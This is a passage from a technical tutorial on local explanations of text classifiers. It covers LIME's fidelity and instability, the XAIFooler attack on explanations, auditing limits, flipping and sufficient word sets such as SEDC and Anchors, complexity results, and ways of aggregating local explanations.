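| Odd length or "medication" | Words removed, length added to surrogate | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| Character fragments | Words removed | 0.92 | 0.020 |
| Character fragments | Characters removed, 5,000 variants | 0.56 | 0.22 |
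| Character fragments | Characters removed, 50,000 variants | 0.86 | 0.060 |
| Character fragments | At most three characters replaced | 0.999 | 0.71 |

The first row shows the successful case, the kernel classifier that the small tree with "kidney" and "pain" imitated earlier. The classifier gave the message a 0.995 probability of being medical, and TextExplainer highlighted words such as "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain". When the tutorial removed six of the highlighted words, the probability fell to 0.376, slightly below the probability for the Christianity newsgroup. This drop is better evidence for the explanation than the accuracy score, because most of the variants were easy.

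The tutorial next uses a deliberately silly classifier that labels a text as medical if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and as atheism otherwise. TextExplainer found "medication" but missed the rule about length, because its surrogate couldn't represent length. A user could tell from the scores of 0.79 and 0.33 that something was wrong. The accuracy rose to 1.00 after the tutorial let the surrogate use whether the length was odd or even, but a user would have to suspect that length mattered before making this change.

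The surrogate's accuracy of 0.79 is about what it would have scored by always answering "medicine". If "medication" remains in 50% to 60% of the variants, and half of the rest have an odd length, then 75% to 80% of the variants are labelled "medicine".

The third classifier adds up weights for fragments of four or five characters, so "medic" might affect its output wherever it appears. TextExplainer removed whole words, and its surrogate scored 0.92 and 0.020. A user couldn't tell from these scores that the classifier doesn't use words. The fit is good because removing a word also removes all the fragments inside it, so on these variants the classifier behaves much as if it had a weight for each word. The surrogate can't predict the effect of misspelling "medication", although it predicts the effect of removing a word well.

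Removing characters instead of words comes closer to the real mechanism, and TextExplainer found that only the first part of "medication" mattered. But the scores got much worse, because there are many more characters than words and 5,000 variants weren't enough to estimate their effects. Even 50,000 variants gave lower accuracy than the word-based version. The explanation with the better scores was therefore the one that missed the mechanism.

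In the last row, the tutorial replaced no more than three characters at a time. Nearly every variant kept the label "medical", so the surrogate could easily reach an accuracy of 0.999. The divergence of 0.71 shows that its probabilities still differed greatly from the classifier's. The classifier was unsure about the original message and gave "medical" a probability of 0.565, while the surrogate gave it 0.958. If the other classes are treated as one, that difference alone gives a divergence of about 0.72.

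A fidelity score therefore depends on the variants the method generated, and holding some back for testing doesn't help if they are the same kind as the rest. According to the tutorial, a score may be high because the variants weren't diverse enough. A user could test for this by fitting the surrogate to deletions and checking its predictions on misspellings, replacements or reordered sentences. If it predicts any of these poorly, the explanation may still be correct for deletions, but it doesn't extend to that kind of change.

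### Different runs, different words

A surrogate can fit well on average and still give different weights when rerun. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this for three neural classifiers with TextExplainer. They compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 variants with the explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for texts of about 11 words, 84% for those of about 29 words, and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words.

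These figures reflect both random variation and the effect of using fewer variants. For long reviews, that effect was large below about 4,000 variants. When LIME was also rerun on the same film reviews with nothing changed, about 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five on average, so a typical rerun replaced nearly one of them.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny closeness values. With the formula they analyse and a width of 0.25, a variant that lacks just one region of the image has a closeness of about one ten-millionth. The penalty then dominates the regression, and the few variants that happen to lie close to the original determine the result. When LIME was run twice on the same image, fewer than 40% of the top regions from either run appeared in both, even with 16,384 variants per run.

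One remedy is to sample close variants more often, instead of sampling evenly and then discounting the distant ones. The explanation's weights approach the same values either way, but with far fewer samples under this method. On images, it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 variants, whereas LIME was still unstable with more than 2,000.

This diagnosis probably matters much less for text, because the closeness formula for text gives higher values. At the same nominal width of 0.25, a 20-word sentence with one word removed has a closeness of 0.995. The average closeness over all of LIME's variants is about 0.5, so few queries are wasted. The problem would return if the neighbourhood were very narrow.

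There are many other remedies. In the survey by Knab and colleagues, 20 of the 48 modified versions of LIME aim to improve stability. Some replace random variants with real examples from the training data, which makes the result repeatable but can give a poor fit where there are few examples. Others use a statistical test to decide how many variants they need, which requires more queries. BayLIME combines the regression with prior beliefs about the weights. The survey lists only two versions as specific to text, and they address speed and fidelity rather than stability.

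Choosing among these methods is hard because half had no public code and many papers compared their method only with ordinary LIME. Perhaps this is partly why LIME remains popular despite its documented instability, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) observes.

Stability is also easy to achieve without improving the explanation. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, as does giving every word a weight of zero. Repeated runs are still useful because they reveal words whose weights change sign, which the user then knows not to rely on. But even a weight that keeps its sign may reflect an arbitrary choice of neighbourhood width or an interaction that the surrogate can't represent.

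### Changing the explanation but not the label

Burger and colleagues also asked whether someone could change an explanation on purpose by making small edits to the text. Their attack, XAIFooler, works as follows:

1. It sets aside common words such as "the" and the words that rank highest in the original explanation.
2. It sorts the remaining words by how much removing each one changes the classifier's prediction.
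3. It tries replacing each word with similar words of the same part of speech.
4. It keeps a replacement if the explanation changes further, the label stays the same and the text keeps a similar meaning.
5. It stops after changing about 10% of the words, or three words in a short text.

In one medical complaint, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (as in "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh, although the classifier's diagnosis stayed the same.

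The next table gives the percentage of the top-ranked words that stayed top-ranked, using DistilBERT as the classifier.

| Texts | Average length | Words compared | Rerun, same text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | Top 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | Top 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Texts labelled for gender bias | 11 | Top 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

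The rerun column is the right baseline, since LIME's explanations change even when the text doesn't. For film reviews, rerunning LIME accounts for 17 percentage points of change, and the attack adds eight. The effect is larger for the shortest texts, but three replacements can be more than a quarter of an 11-word text, and random replacements changed the explanations almost as much. XAIFooler's advantage on these texts was mostly in preserving the meaning better.

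How strong the attack looks also depends heavily on how one measures a change in an explanation. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested nine similarity measures, counting an attack as successful if the similarity between the two explanations fell below a threshold. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

On the symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50%, the attack succeeded 98% of the time by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. It succeeded 24% of the time by a measure that gives more weight to the top of the lists. Part of the difference comes from synonyms. If the attack changes "vomit" to "puked", the Jaccard index counts them as unrelated words, even though both explanations point to the same symptom. When the researchers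 gave partial credit for synonyms, the success rate by the Jaccard index fell from 98% to 8%.

These small edits can also make the text sound unnatural. In an example from the 2025 paper, a patient's "over-the-counter pain relievers" became "agony relievers", and further edits changed "having headaches" to "assuming headaches". A classifier might well treat such a text differently, in which case a different explanation would be correct.

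Keeping the label the same doesn't rule this out. A review could remain positive while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.6, or while the classifier starts to rely on other words. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found SHAP more stable than LIME, but notes of its own stability test that a faithful explanation has to change for some rewordings that keep the label. To show that LIME is at fault, one would have to find that the classifier's scores barely change between matching variants of the two texts.

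### What an outsider can check

In XAIFooler, an attacker edits the text, but the company that runs the classifier may also want to mislead. For example, a company that screens job applications has a reason to supply explanations that make it look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out what an outside auditor could check. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool what they have received. The auditor sees a random collection of real cases, with the classifier's label and the company's explanation for each, but can't choose new cases to test.

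In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple rule that should reproduce the classifier's labels inside that region. The rule's error is the chance that it gives a random case from the region a different label than the classifier does. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations have an error above some limit, such as 10%.

To measure a rule's error, the auditor needs other cases that fall in the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random case falls in the smallest of the regions. The central result is that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to

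1 ÷ λ

If the smallest region contains one case in 100, a few thousand cases will include dozens from it. If it contains one in a billion, the auditor would need about a billion cases to expect even one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditing method with too few cases, however it uses the data, will fail at least a third of the time on some classifier and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with enough cases, and the number it needs depends on λ in nearly the same way as the minimum in their proof.

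A company could make its regions larger, but then its simple rules might no longer fit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the classifier labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball-shaped region must either be wrong at least a sixth of the time or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the cases, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. At the other extreme, a region that contains only the case itself allows a perfect rule that explains nothing, much like the perfect fit to single-word deletions.

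Their proofs concern continuous data, so the exact numbers don't carry over to text, but the basic difficulty is, if anything, worse there. LIME's neighbourhood for a 200-word review consists of copies of that review with some words missing, and hardly anyone will ever submit such a copy. An auditor could collect a million genuine reviews and their explanations without finding one that can be used to test another's word weights.

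Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. For deletion-based explanations of text, permission to submit chosen texts would already help a lot. The auditor could make 5,000 variants of one review and compare the classifier's scores with the explanation's predictions, as long as the company didn't recognise the variants and answer them differently. Without that permission, the auditor would need explanations that cover many real texts. For example, the auditor could use an ordinary collection of reviews to test a claim about every review that contains "worst".

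## Which words fix or flip the label, and are they easier to find locally?

A reader can apply a claim such as "every review that contains 'worst' is negative" without arithmetic, because it names a word and a label and uses no word weights. Some local explanations also name a set of words instead of giving each word a number. A flipping set is a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. A sufficient set is a set of words that keeps the label fixed under every allowed change to the other words.

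An invented classifier scores the five-word review "Warm, funny and never dull". It gives one point for "warm" and one for "funny", and subtracts two if "dull" appears without "never". A review with at least one point is positive. The full review has two points.

There are only 32 variants, so we can find every flipping set by hand. Removing "never" lowers the score by two points and makes the review negative. If "never" stays, the label changes only if we remove both "warm" and "funny". Any other removal that changes the label includes one of these two sets, so they are the only flipping sets.

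A sufficient set has to include "never", because otherwise removing that word could change the label. It also needs "warm" or "funny" to supply a point.

| Flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| never | never, warm |
| warm, funny | never, funny |

Every sufficient set shares a word with every flipping set. If a sufficient set and a flipping set had no word in common, we could remove the flipping set while keeping the sufficient set, and the label would have to both change and stay the same.

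"Dull" is in none of the four sets, although "never" matters only because of it. Removing both words leaves the review positive, so removing an extra word can undo a flip, which the sets alone don't show.

### Removing words until the label changes

Martens and Provost introduced flipping sets for documents. In their definition, a set of words E explains why a classifier C gave document D its label if:

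1. every word in E occurs in D;
2. C(D without E) ≠ C(D);
3. no smaller set made only of words from E also changes the label.

The obvious way to find such a set is to try every single word, then every pair, and so on. This works for a tweet, but a page with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Martens and Provost therefore use a search called SEDC:

1. It removes each word alone and records the score. If the label changes, that word is a flipping set.
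2. Among the removals that haven't changed the label, it picks the one that lowered the score most, and tries adding each of the remaining words to it.
3. It records any set that changes the label and ignores larger sets that contain it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

For a linear classifier, the first set that SEDC finds is always as small as possible. Each word contributes separately to the score, so removing the ten words with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as removing any other ten. If removing those ten doesn't change the label, removing any other ten won't either.

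With a nonlinear classifier, a shorter set than SEDC's may exist. Martens and Provost looked for one by swapping several words in a set for fewer words from outside it. This shortened the set by one word in under 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation. They skipped the swaps when there were more than 5,000 combinations to try, so this is only moderate evidence that SEDC's sets were close to the shortest.

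They tested the search on the web pages with adult content, limiting sets to 30 words. It explained 84% of the pages for a linear classifier and 82% for a nonlinear one. The smallest sets averaged 15.1 words for the linear classifier and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first set took about three seconds with the linear classifier and almost three minutes with the nonlinear one, where each query took longer.

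Most of the unexplained pages had too much evidence. One page needed 35 words removed before its label changed, while a wrongly flagged page needed only two, "searches" and "airline". The smallest set of words whose removal changed the label averaged 9.2 words for wrongly flagged pages and 15.3 for correctly flagged ones. This is convenient for developers, who most want to understand the mistakes.

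Redundant evidence has the opposite effect on sufficient sets. If any one of 40 words on a page is enough to get it flagged, the only flipping set contains all 40, but each word is a sufficient set by itself. So when the label is obvious, a flipping set is a cumbersome explanation.

For the linear classifier, SEDC also found an average of 12 equally short flipping sets per page, although it stopped searching once it had ten sets of any length. Someone who sees only one of these sets may think its words are special, when many other combinations would also have flipped the label.

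SEDC is meant to explain why a page was flagged, because a page that wasn't flagged may contain nothing suspicious, and then there is nothing to remove. But it found an explanation for all 46 adult pages that the linear classifier had missed. Removing "watch" and "bikini" got one of them flagged, so those words had outweighed the adult ones.

Martens and Provost ran a second study on newsgroup messages sorted by topic. They report that the word sets were again short, varied from document to document, and exposed errors in the data and faults in the classifiers. *Tutorial TextData SEDC* applies the search to messages from the same collection to find words whose removal stops a classifier from labelling a message "Medical".

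### Words that almost always keep the label

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, approach the problem from the other side. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these words are present, the label holds". It doesn't have to hold for every variant, only for a required share of them:

precision(A) = share of the variants keeping all the words in A that get the original label

An anchor is usually required to have a precision of at least 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", which the classifier labelled positive, the anchor was "not" and "bad" together, because neither word was enough alone.

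In the example above, suppose each word outside the anchor has an even chance of being removed. "Warm" then has a precision of 0.75, because it fails in the quarter of cases where "never" is missing and "dull" is present. "Never" and "warm" together have a precision of 1, so they pass.

Ribeiro and colleagues build an anchor one word at a time. At each step, the search estimates the precision of every possible addition from a sample of variants and keeps the best. It spends most of its queries on the leading candidates and stops once there is enough statistical confidence that the precision is high enough. If several anchors qualify, the goal is to find the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all variants that contain its words. In practice the search looks for a short anchor, because short anchors usually have greater coverage.

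In one of their examples, a system that answers questions about photographs was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" and correctly answered "dog". The anchor was just the word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture, a problem that could not be seen from the correct answer alone.

As Ribeiro and colleagues argue, readers can easily tell when an anchor applies, because they only have to check whether its words are present. But its precision is measured on variants of one sentence and may not hold for other sentences that contain the same words. For example, a precision of 0.95 for "This movie is not bad" does not guarantee that the classifier will call "The plot is bad and the acting is not much better" positive, even though both sentences contain "not" and "bad".

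### Which words Anchors picks

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) checked how Anchors behaves on classifiers whose workings are known. The original Anchors paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but the default software replaces them with an "unknown word" token. Lopardo and colleagues proved that the software's sampling is equivalent to flipping a coin for each word outside the anchor to decide whether to replace it. Unlike LIME, Anchors treats each occurrence of a word separately.

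They analysed an idealised version that tries every anchor, keeps the shortest ones that meet the requirement, and picks the most precise of those. As in Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis of LIME, the classifiers take TF-IDF values as input. If such a classifier ignores a word, the idealised version never includes that word in an anchor. The actual software sometimes includes such words, because it estimates precision from samples and takes shortcuts in its search.

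A more surprising result is that repeating an important word can make it disappear from the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For a review that uses each word once, the anchor is "very" and "good", as it should be. If "very" occurs m times and the anchor contains only "good", then

precision = 1 − (½)ᵐ

With four uses of "very", this is 0.9375, so the anchor must still include "very". With five, it is about 0.969, and "good" alone is enough. The classifier's label depends on "very" just as much as before, but a random variant rarely loses every copy. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the actual software 100 times on such reviews, "very" usually dropped out of the anchor at the fifth use.

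For linear classifiers, Anchors has been shown to add only words that favour the label, in order of their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that are rare across the collection. The number of times a word occurs in the review affects its contribution to the score but not its place in the order.

They compared this prediction with the software's output on three sets of reviews, using the Jaccard index to measure overlap, which is 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for IMDb reviews. For reviews where the classifier's probability was below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59, respectively.

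Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to confident predictions having many valid anchors, from which the software picks one more or less at random. An anchor is therefore least informative for the classifier's most confident predictions. Suppose the classifier still labels a long rave review positive in 97% of variants with half the words missing. Almost any single word, including "the", would then pass the test for an anchor.

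They found a similar pattern in small neural networks, using the network's gradient in place of the coefficients. The overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. This result is experimental, and they only conjecture that it extends to other differentiable classifiers.

### Words that provably keep the label

A precision of 0.95 leaves room for exceptions. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, allow none. An optimal robust explanation is the smallest set of words that keeps the label under every allowed substitution of the others. (Users can also give each word a cost and ask for the cheapest set.)

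The definition depends heavily on which substitutions are allowed. If any word could replace any other, the smallest set that fixes the label would usually be the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues instead take the k words closest to each original word in the embedding space and draw the smallest box that contains them. The label must hold for every point in the box, which includes all k substitutes and many points that don't correspond to any word.

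Querying every combination of substitutes would take far too long, so La Malfa and colleagues use verification programs that read the network's weights and either prove that the label holds throughout the boxes or return a counterexample. The method therefore doesn't work on a black box. One version of their search works like this:

1. It proposes a set of words to keep, starting with the empty set.
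2. The verifier looks for a substitution of the other words that changes the label.
3. If there is one, the search notes which words changed. Every robust explanation must contain at least one of them.
4. It proposes the smallest set that contains a word from every list so far, and returns to step 2.

When the verifier finds no counterexample, the current set is an optimal explanation because it keeps the label and no smaller set contains a word from every list.

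They tested the method on 40 texts of at most 100 words from each of three sentiment datasets. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, compared with about 66 million in DistilBERT. When each word could move up to 0.01 in the embedding space, their faster algorithm took about 8 seconds on average. At 0.1, it took about 42 minutes on average, with a spread nearly as large.

The guarantee can also be used to test for bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can change the label. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word. In a review of an Austin Powers film, the search found no robust explanation without the names, so the label depended on them.

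They also checked whether anchors were robust. For one type of network on SST, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% of them kept the label throughout the boxes. For another type, the average precision was 0.995, but none of the anchors kept the label throughout the boxes. On tweets, 7.5% and 5.4% of the anchors did.

These results are less damaging to Anchors than they sound, because a single exception makes an anchor fail, even if it is a point in the box that no real word occupies. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that anchors aren't designed to rule out every such exception. Their method can also repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust.

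### Four levels of difficulty

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for linear classifiers, it is harder to find such a set for the whole classifier than for a single text. For decision trees and neural networks, they show that the global set is easier to find, even though it has to work for every text.

Their results use the standard classes of computational difficulty, which describe how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case:

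- **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.
- **NP** contains the questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof takes very long.
- **coNP** is the mirror image, where a "no" has a short proof. "Is this set of words sufficient?" is an example, because one text that keeps the words but gets a different label proves that the answer is no.
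- **The second level** of the hierarchy contains questions such as "Is there a sufficient set of at most five words?" Even if someone hands us the right five words, we still have to rule out every counterexample.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP contain problems outside P, and that the second level contains even harder ones, but nobody has proved either claim.

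Bassan and colleagues consider classifiers that take n on-off features as input. For text, each feature could record whether a particular word is present. A set of features is locally sufficient for one text if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the same label, whatever values the others take. It is globally sufficient if this is true for every text, so the label depends only on the features in the set.

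In the table, the local result comes before the slash and the global one after it. Every entry other than P means the problem is complete for that class.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / coNP | P / P | coNP / coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P / coNP | NP / P | second level / coNP |
| Is this feature in every sufficient set? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP |
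| Is this feature in no minimal sufficient set? | coNP / coNP | coNP / P | second level / coNP |

The local check in the third row takes one query, as it did for "never" in the five-word review, because a feature is in every sufficient set for a text if and only if changing that feature alone changes the label. The global check is whether this holds for every possible text, which is much harder to determine for a neural network.

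### Why the smallest set can be easier to find globally

The most surprising result, in the second row, is that finding a smallest sufficient set is easier globally than locally for trees and networks, because there is only one minimal global set.

To see why, suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and x and z are any two texts that agree on the features S and T share. A third text that copies x on the features in S and z everywhere else matches x on all of S, so it has the same label as x. It also matches z on all of T, so it has the same label as z. So x and z have the same label, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. Two different minimal sets therefore can't both exist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set.

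The search can therefore test features one at a time, in any order, and discard those that never matter. For a network with 1,000 features, this takes about 1,000 calls to a verifier. The minimal set it finds is also the shortest possible.

This shortcut doesn't work for local sets, because a single text can have many minimal ones. For example, a classifier might label a text positive if it contains at least 11 of 21 words of praise. For a text with all 21, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 352,716 such sets. The only minimal global set contains all 21 words, since changing any one of them can change the label of some text. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal local sets can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of words.

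The smallest set can still be easy to find when there are many sets. For linear classifiers, like the one in this example, we can find it by fixing features one at a time, starting with those that could push the score furthest toward the other label if they changed. We stop when changing all the remaining features together can't flip the label.

Linear classifiers are harder to explain globally because we have to check whether a word ever matters. Suppose three words have weights of 6, 10 and 15, a fourth has a weight of 1, and a text is labeled positive if its weights total at least 17. The fourth word matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 16, as 6 and 10 do. If the threshold were 20, they would have to add up to 19, which is impossible, so the fourth word would never matter. With thousands of words, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is hard in the worst case but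 much easier if the weights are whole numbers of two or three digits.

A global set may be easier to find, but it is less informative. If we treat the 32 variants of the five-word review as all the possible texts, the invented classifier's global set is "warm", "funny", "never" and "dull". It lists the words that ever matter but doesn't show which label they lead to. For a real text classifier, the global set might be most of the vocabulary.

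### Allowing exceptions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, make the same criticism of global sets and relax the definition so that the label only has to hold with a certain probability. For a single text, this is the idea behind an anchor's precision. They extend it to global sets by averaging that probability over texts, which in effect measures how often a text picked at random has the same label as a second text that matches it on the chosen features.

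With exceptions allowed, the minimal global set is no longer unique, and there can again be exponentially many. Local and global sets still differ because fixing one more feature never lowers the global average, a property called monotonicity, but can lower the local probability.

The five-word review shows how. If each word has an even chance of being removed, 56% of its variants are positive. If "dull" always stays, only 37.5% are, so fixing an extra word has made the original label less likely. The global average moves the other way:

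| Words fixed | Chance of keeping this review's label | Chance that two matching variants share a label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.563 | 0.508 |
| dull | 0.375 | 0.578 |

If 37.5% of the variants with "dull" are positive, then 62.5% are negative, and two of them chosen at random share a label with probability 0.375² + 0.625², or about 0.53. Without "dull" the probability is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63. The average of the two probabilities is 0.578. Splitting the variants into groups can't lower this average, because the mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean.

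Monotonicity makes a simple search reliable. The search starts with all the features and removes the least useful one at a time, stopping when any further removal would take the probability below the target. The resulting set is always minimal in the global case, but in the local case it may still contain a smaller set that works.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for decision trees with independent features, the global search takes polynomial time, while the local problem cannot be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP. They prove a similar gap for neural networks and tree ensembles when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

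The global problem is easier on a fixed dataset partly because the requirement is weaker. If the chosen words distinguish every text in the collection from every other, each text matches only itself, and the set of words scores a perfect 1. In principle, 14 on-off features can tell 10,000 texts apart, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

The paper also covers how close a fast method can get to the smallest set. If the features are independent, the global score for flipping sets is submodular, meaning that a feature adds less to a larger set. The global score for sufficient sets is supermodular, so a feature adds more to a larger set. Neither pattern holds for the local scores.

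To find a global flipping set, a search can add the best feature at each step. Because added features have diminishing returns, the resulting set is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of texts. For 10,000 texts the logarithm is about 9, so the set could still be many times longer than necessary. For local flipping sets, no fast method can guarantee any limit on the excess length unless P = NP.

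### Why one sentence can still be simpler

These theorems use "local" in a different sense from the earlier argument that a classifier is simpler to describe around one sentence, which is why they seem to contradict it. That argument compared a function of the 20 words in a sentence with a function of the whole vocabulary. Bassan and colleagues compare two questions about the same function of the same n features. Their local question starts from one text but lets every feature outside the chosen set take any value in the whole domain.

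For a classifier with 73,730 on-off features, these changes would include adding words to the review as well as removing them. A set that keeps "Warm, funny and never dull" positive would have to work even if someone added "worst" and "boring", so it might need to specify that many words are absent. The sets in the five-word example only had to withstand deletions.

We could apply the theorems to one sentence by treating its masks as the whole domain. The local question would then be about the full sentence, and the global one about all of its masks. A computer can answer both questions for a 20-word sentence, because it can query every mask in minutes. It can then find the sufficient sets of words by working down from the full sentence. A set is sufficient if the variant that keeps only those words has the right label and every set with one more word is also sufficient. This requires about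 ten million further checks, which take seconds. For a 300-word review, trying every mask is impossible, so the worst-case results matter again.

The theorems about sufficient sets also concern exact answers, while LIME fits approximate weights to a few thousand samples. According to the 2024 paper's results on counting, calculating the exact share of cases in which a set keeps the label is, as far as anyone knows, harder than problems at the second level. This holds for both neural networks and linear classifiers, locally and globally. But 1,000 random variants are enough to estimate an anchor's precision to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time.

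Sampling can't rule out rare exceptions, however. If one variant in 1,000 changes the label, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of missing them all.

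## What do explanations of single sentences show about the whole classifier?

An anchor's precision and a word's weight both describe how the classifier behaves on variants of one sentence, but readers who see that a word mattered in one review tend to conclude that the classifier relies on that word in general.

A word may have a weight of +0.4 in half of the reviews that contain it and −0.4 in the rest, as "unpredictable" might in a mixture of film and car reviews. Someone who reads the explanation of one film review will wrongly expect the word to raise a car review's score too. Averaging the weights doesn't solve the problem, because they cancel to 0. The average of their absolute values is 0.4, which shows that the word matters but not in which direction.

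A single explanation can disprove the claim that something never affects a classifier. If deleting a name changes the label of one review, then names sometimes affect the classifier. Showing that names never affect it is much harder, because a name that makes no difference in a thousand reviews may still change the label of the next one. Most claims people want to make are about what a classifier usually does, and these need explanations of many texts.

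### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way of choosing explanations for someone who has time to read only a few. Their method, submodular pick or SP-LIME, works as follows:

1. It explains every text in a collection.
2. It gives each word an importance score, based on the word's weights in all the texts.
3. It picks the text whose explanation contains the words with the largest total importance.
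4. It picks further texts in the same way, but counts only words that haven't appeared in the explanations it has already picked.

If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in text i, the importance of the word is

Iⱼ = √(|W₁ⱼ| + |W₂ⱼ| + … + |W_Nⱼ|)

Here is an invented collection of three reviews, with two words in each explanation.

| Review | Explanation | Total importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | wonderful (+0.5), plot (+0.2) | 1.45 |
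| B | wonderful (+0.4), acting (+0.3) | 1.50 |
| C | dull (−0.6), plot (−0.05) | 1.27 |

SP-LIME picks review B first. Review A would then add only "plot", with an importance of 0.50, while C would add both "dull" and "plot", so SP-LIME picks C next. These two explanations together show the reader all four words.

The drawback is that the reader sees "plot" only once, with a weight of −0.05, and never learns that its weight was +0.2 in review A. SP-LIME avoids repetition, but seeing the same word in several reviews would let a reader check whether its weight is consistent.

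According to van der Linden and colleagues, the original evaluation compared SP-LIME only with a random choice of texts. People who saw the explanations SP-LIME chose made better decisions, for example when comparing two models, but this doesn't show that the chosen texts were representative of the classifier's behaviour.

### Adding up the weights

Another approach is to combine the weights from all the texts into one list of important words. Van der Linden and colleagues call this Global Aggregations of Local Explanations, or GALE, and they compared three formulas for it:

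- **Square root:** the importance score from SP-LIME.
- **Average:** the sum of the word's absolute weights, divided by the number of texts where its weight isn't zero.
- **Homogeneity-weighted:** the square-root score, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that is high if the word matters mainly in texts of one class.

The factor comes from the entropy of the word's importance across the classes:

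Hⱼ = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

factor = 1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) ÷ (H_max − H_min)

To get p_c, the method calculates the word's square-root score separately for the texts that the classifier assigned to each class, then divides the score for class c by the total. H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

The next table applies the formulas to four words in an invented collection of positive and negative reviews. "The" and "unpredictable" matter equally in both classes, while the other two words occur only in positive reviews.

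| Word | Texts | Average size of weight | Square-root score | Homogeneity-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9,000 | 0.01 | 9.5 | 0 |
| superb | 100 | 0.40 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| unpredictable | 100 | 0.40 | 6.3 | 0 |
| zestful | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each formula misranks at least one word. The square root puts "the" first because it is common, and the average puts "zestful" first based on one review. The homogeneity-weighted score orders three of the words sensibly but drops "unpredictable" completely, because it can't distinguish a word that hardly matters from one whose effect depends on the topic.

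Van der Linden and colleagues tested the formulas on two neural networks. One classified the sentiment of sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews with 85% accuracy, and the other sorted newsgroup messages into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. The researchers removed words from each text in the order of the global list and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell from its original value. For example, if the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7 and then 0.4 as two words are removed, the falls are 0 (before any removal), 0.2 and 0.5, and the text's score is their average, 0.23. This measure is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

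Removing words in the order of the square-root list worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first few words removed had no more effect than random ones. The average did best on sentiment, by a small margin, and the homogeneity-weighted score did best on the newsgroups. Averaging over all 20 topics can hide the importance of a word like "hockey", which may matter a lot in messages about hockey and very little elsewhere.

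### Why two comparisons disagree

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) compared the same formulas using Anchors instead of LIME and got nearly the opposite result. The average performed worst, while the square root and the homogeneity-weighted score were about as good as their new formula.

A word is an anchor by itself if keeping that one word is enough to preserve the label in most variants of the text. The average is the share of a word's occurrences that are anchors, so a word that occurs once can score a perfect 1. For spam reviews of home and kitchen products, the top words by the average included "castle", "visited", "wars" and "kumar". The top words by the square root included "great", "love" and "best", but also "and", "my" and "I".

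Their new formula assumes that some anchors are mistakes, and estimates how likely each word is to be a real one. With the setting they used, a word's score before a final smoothing step is

2 × (its share of all anchor occurrences) − (its share of all other occurrences)

If "the" accounts for 2% of the anchors and 5% of the other words, its score is −1%. A word that accounts for 3% of the anchors and 0.2% of the other words gets 5.8%. The top words for the same spam reviews were "great", "love", "best", "excellent" and "perfect".

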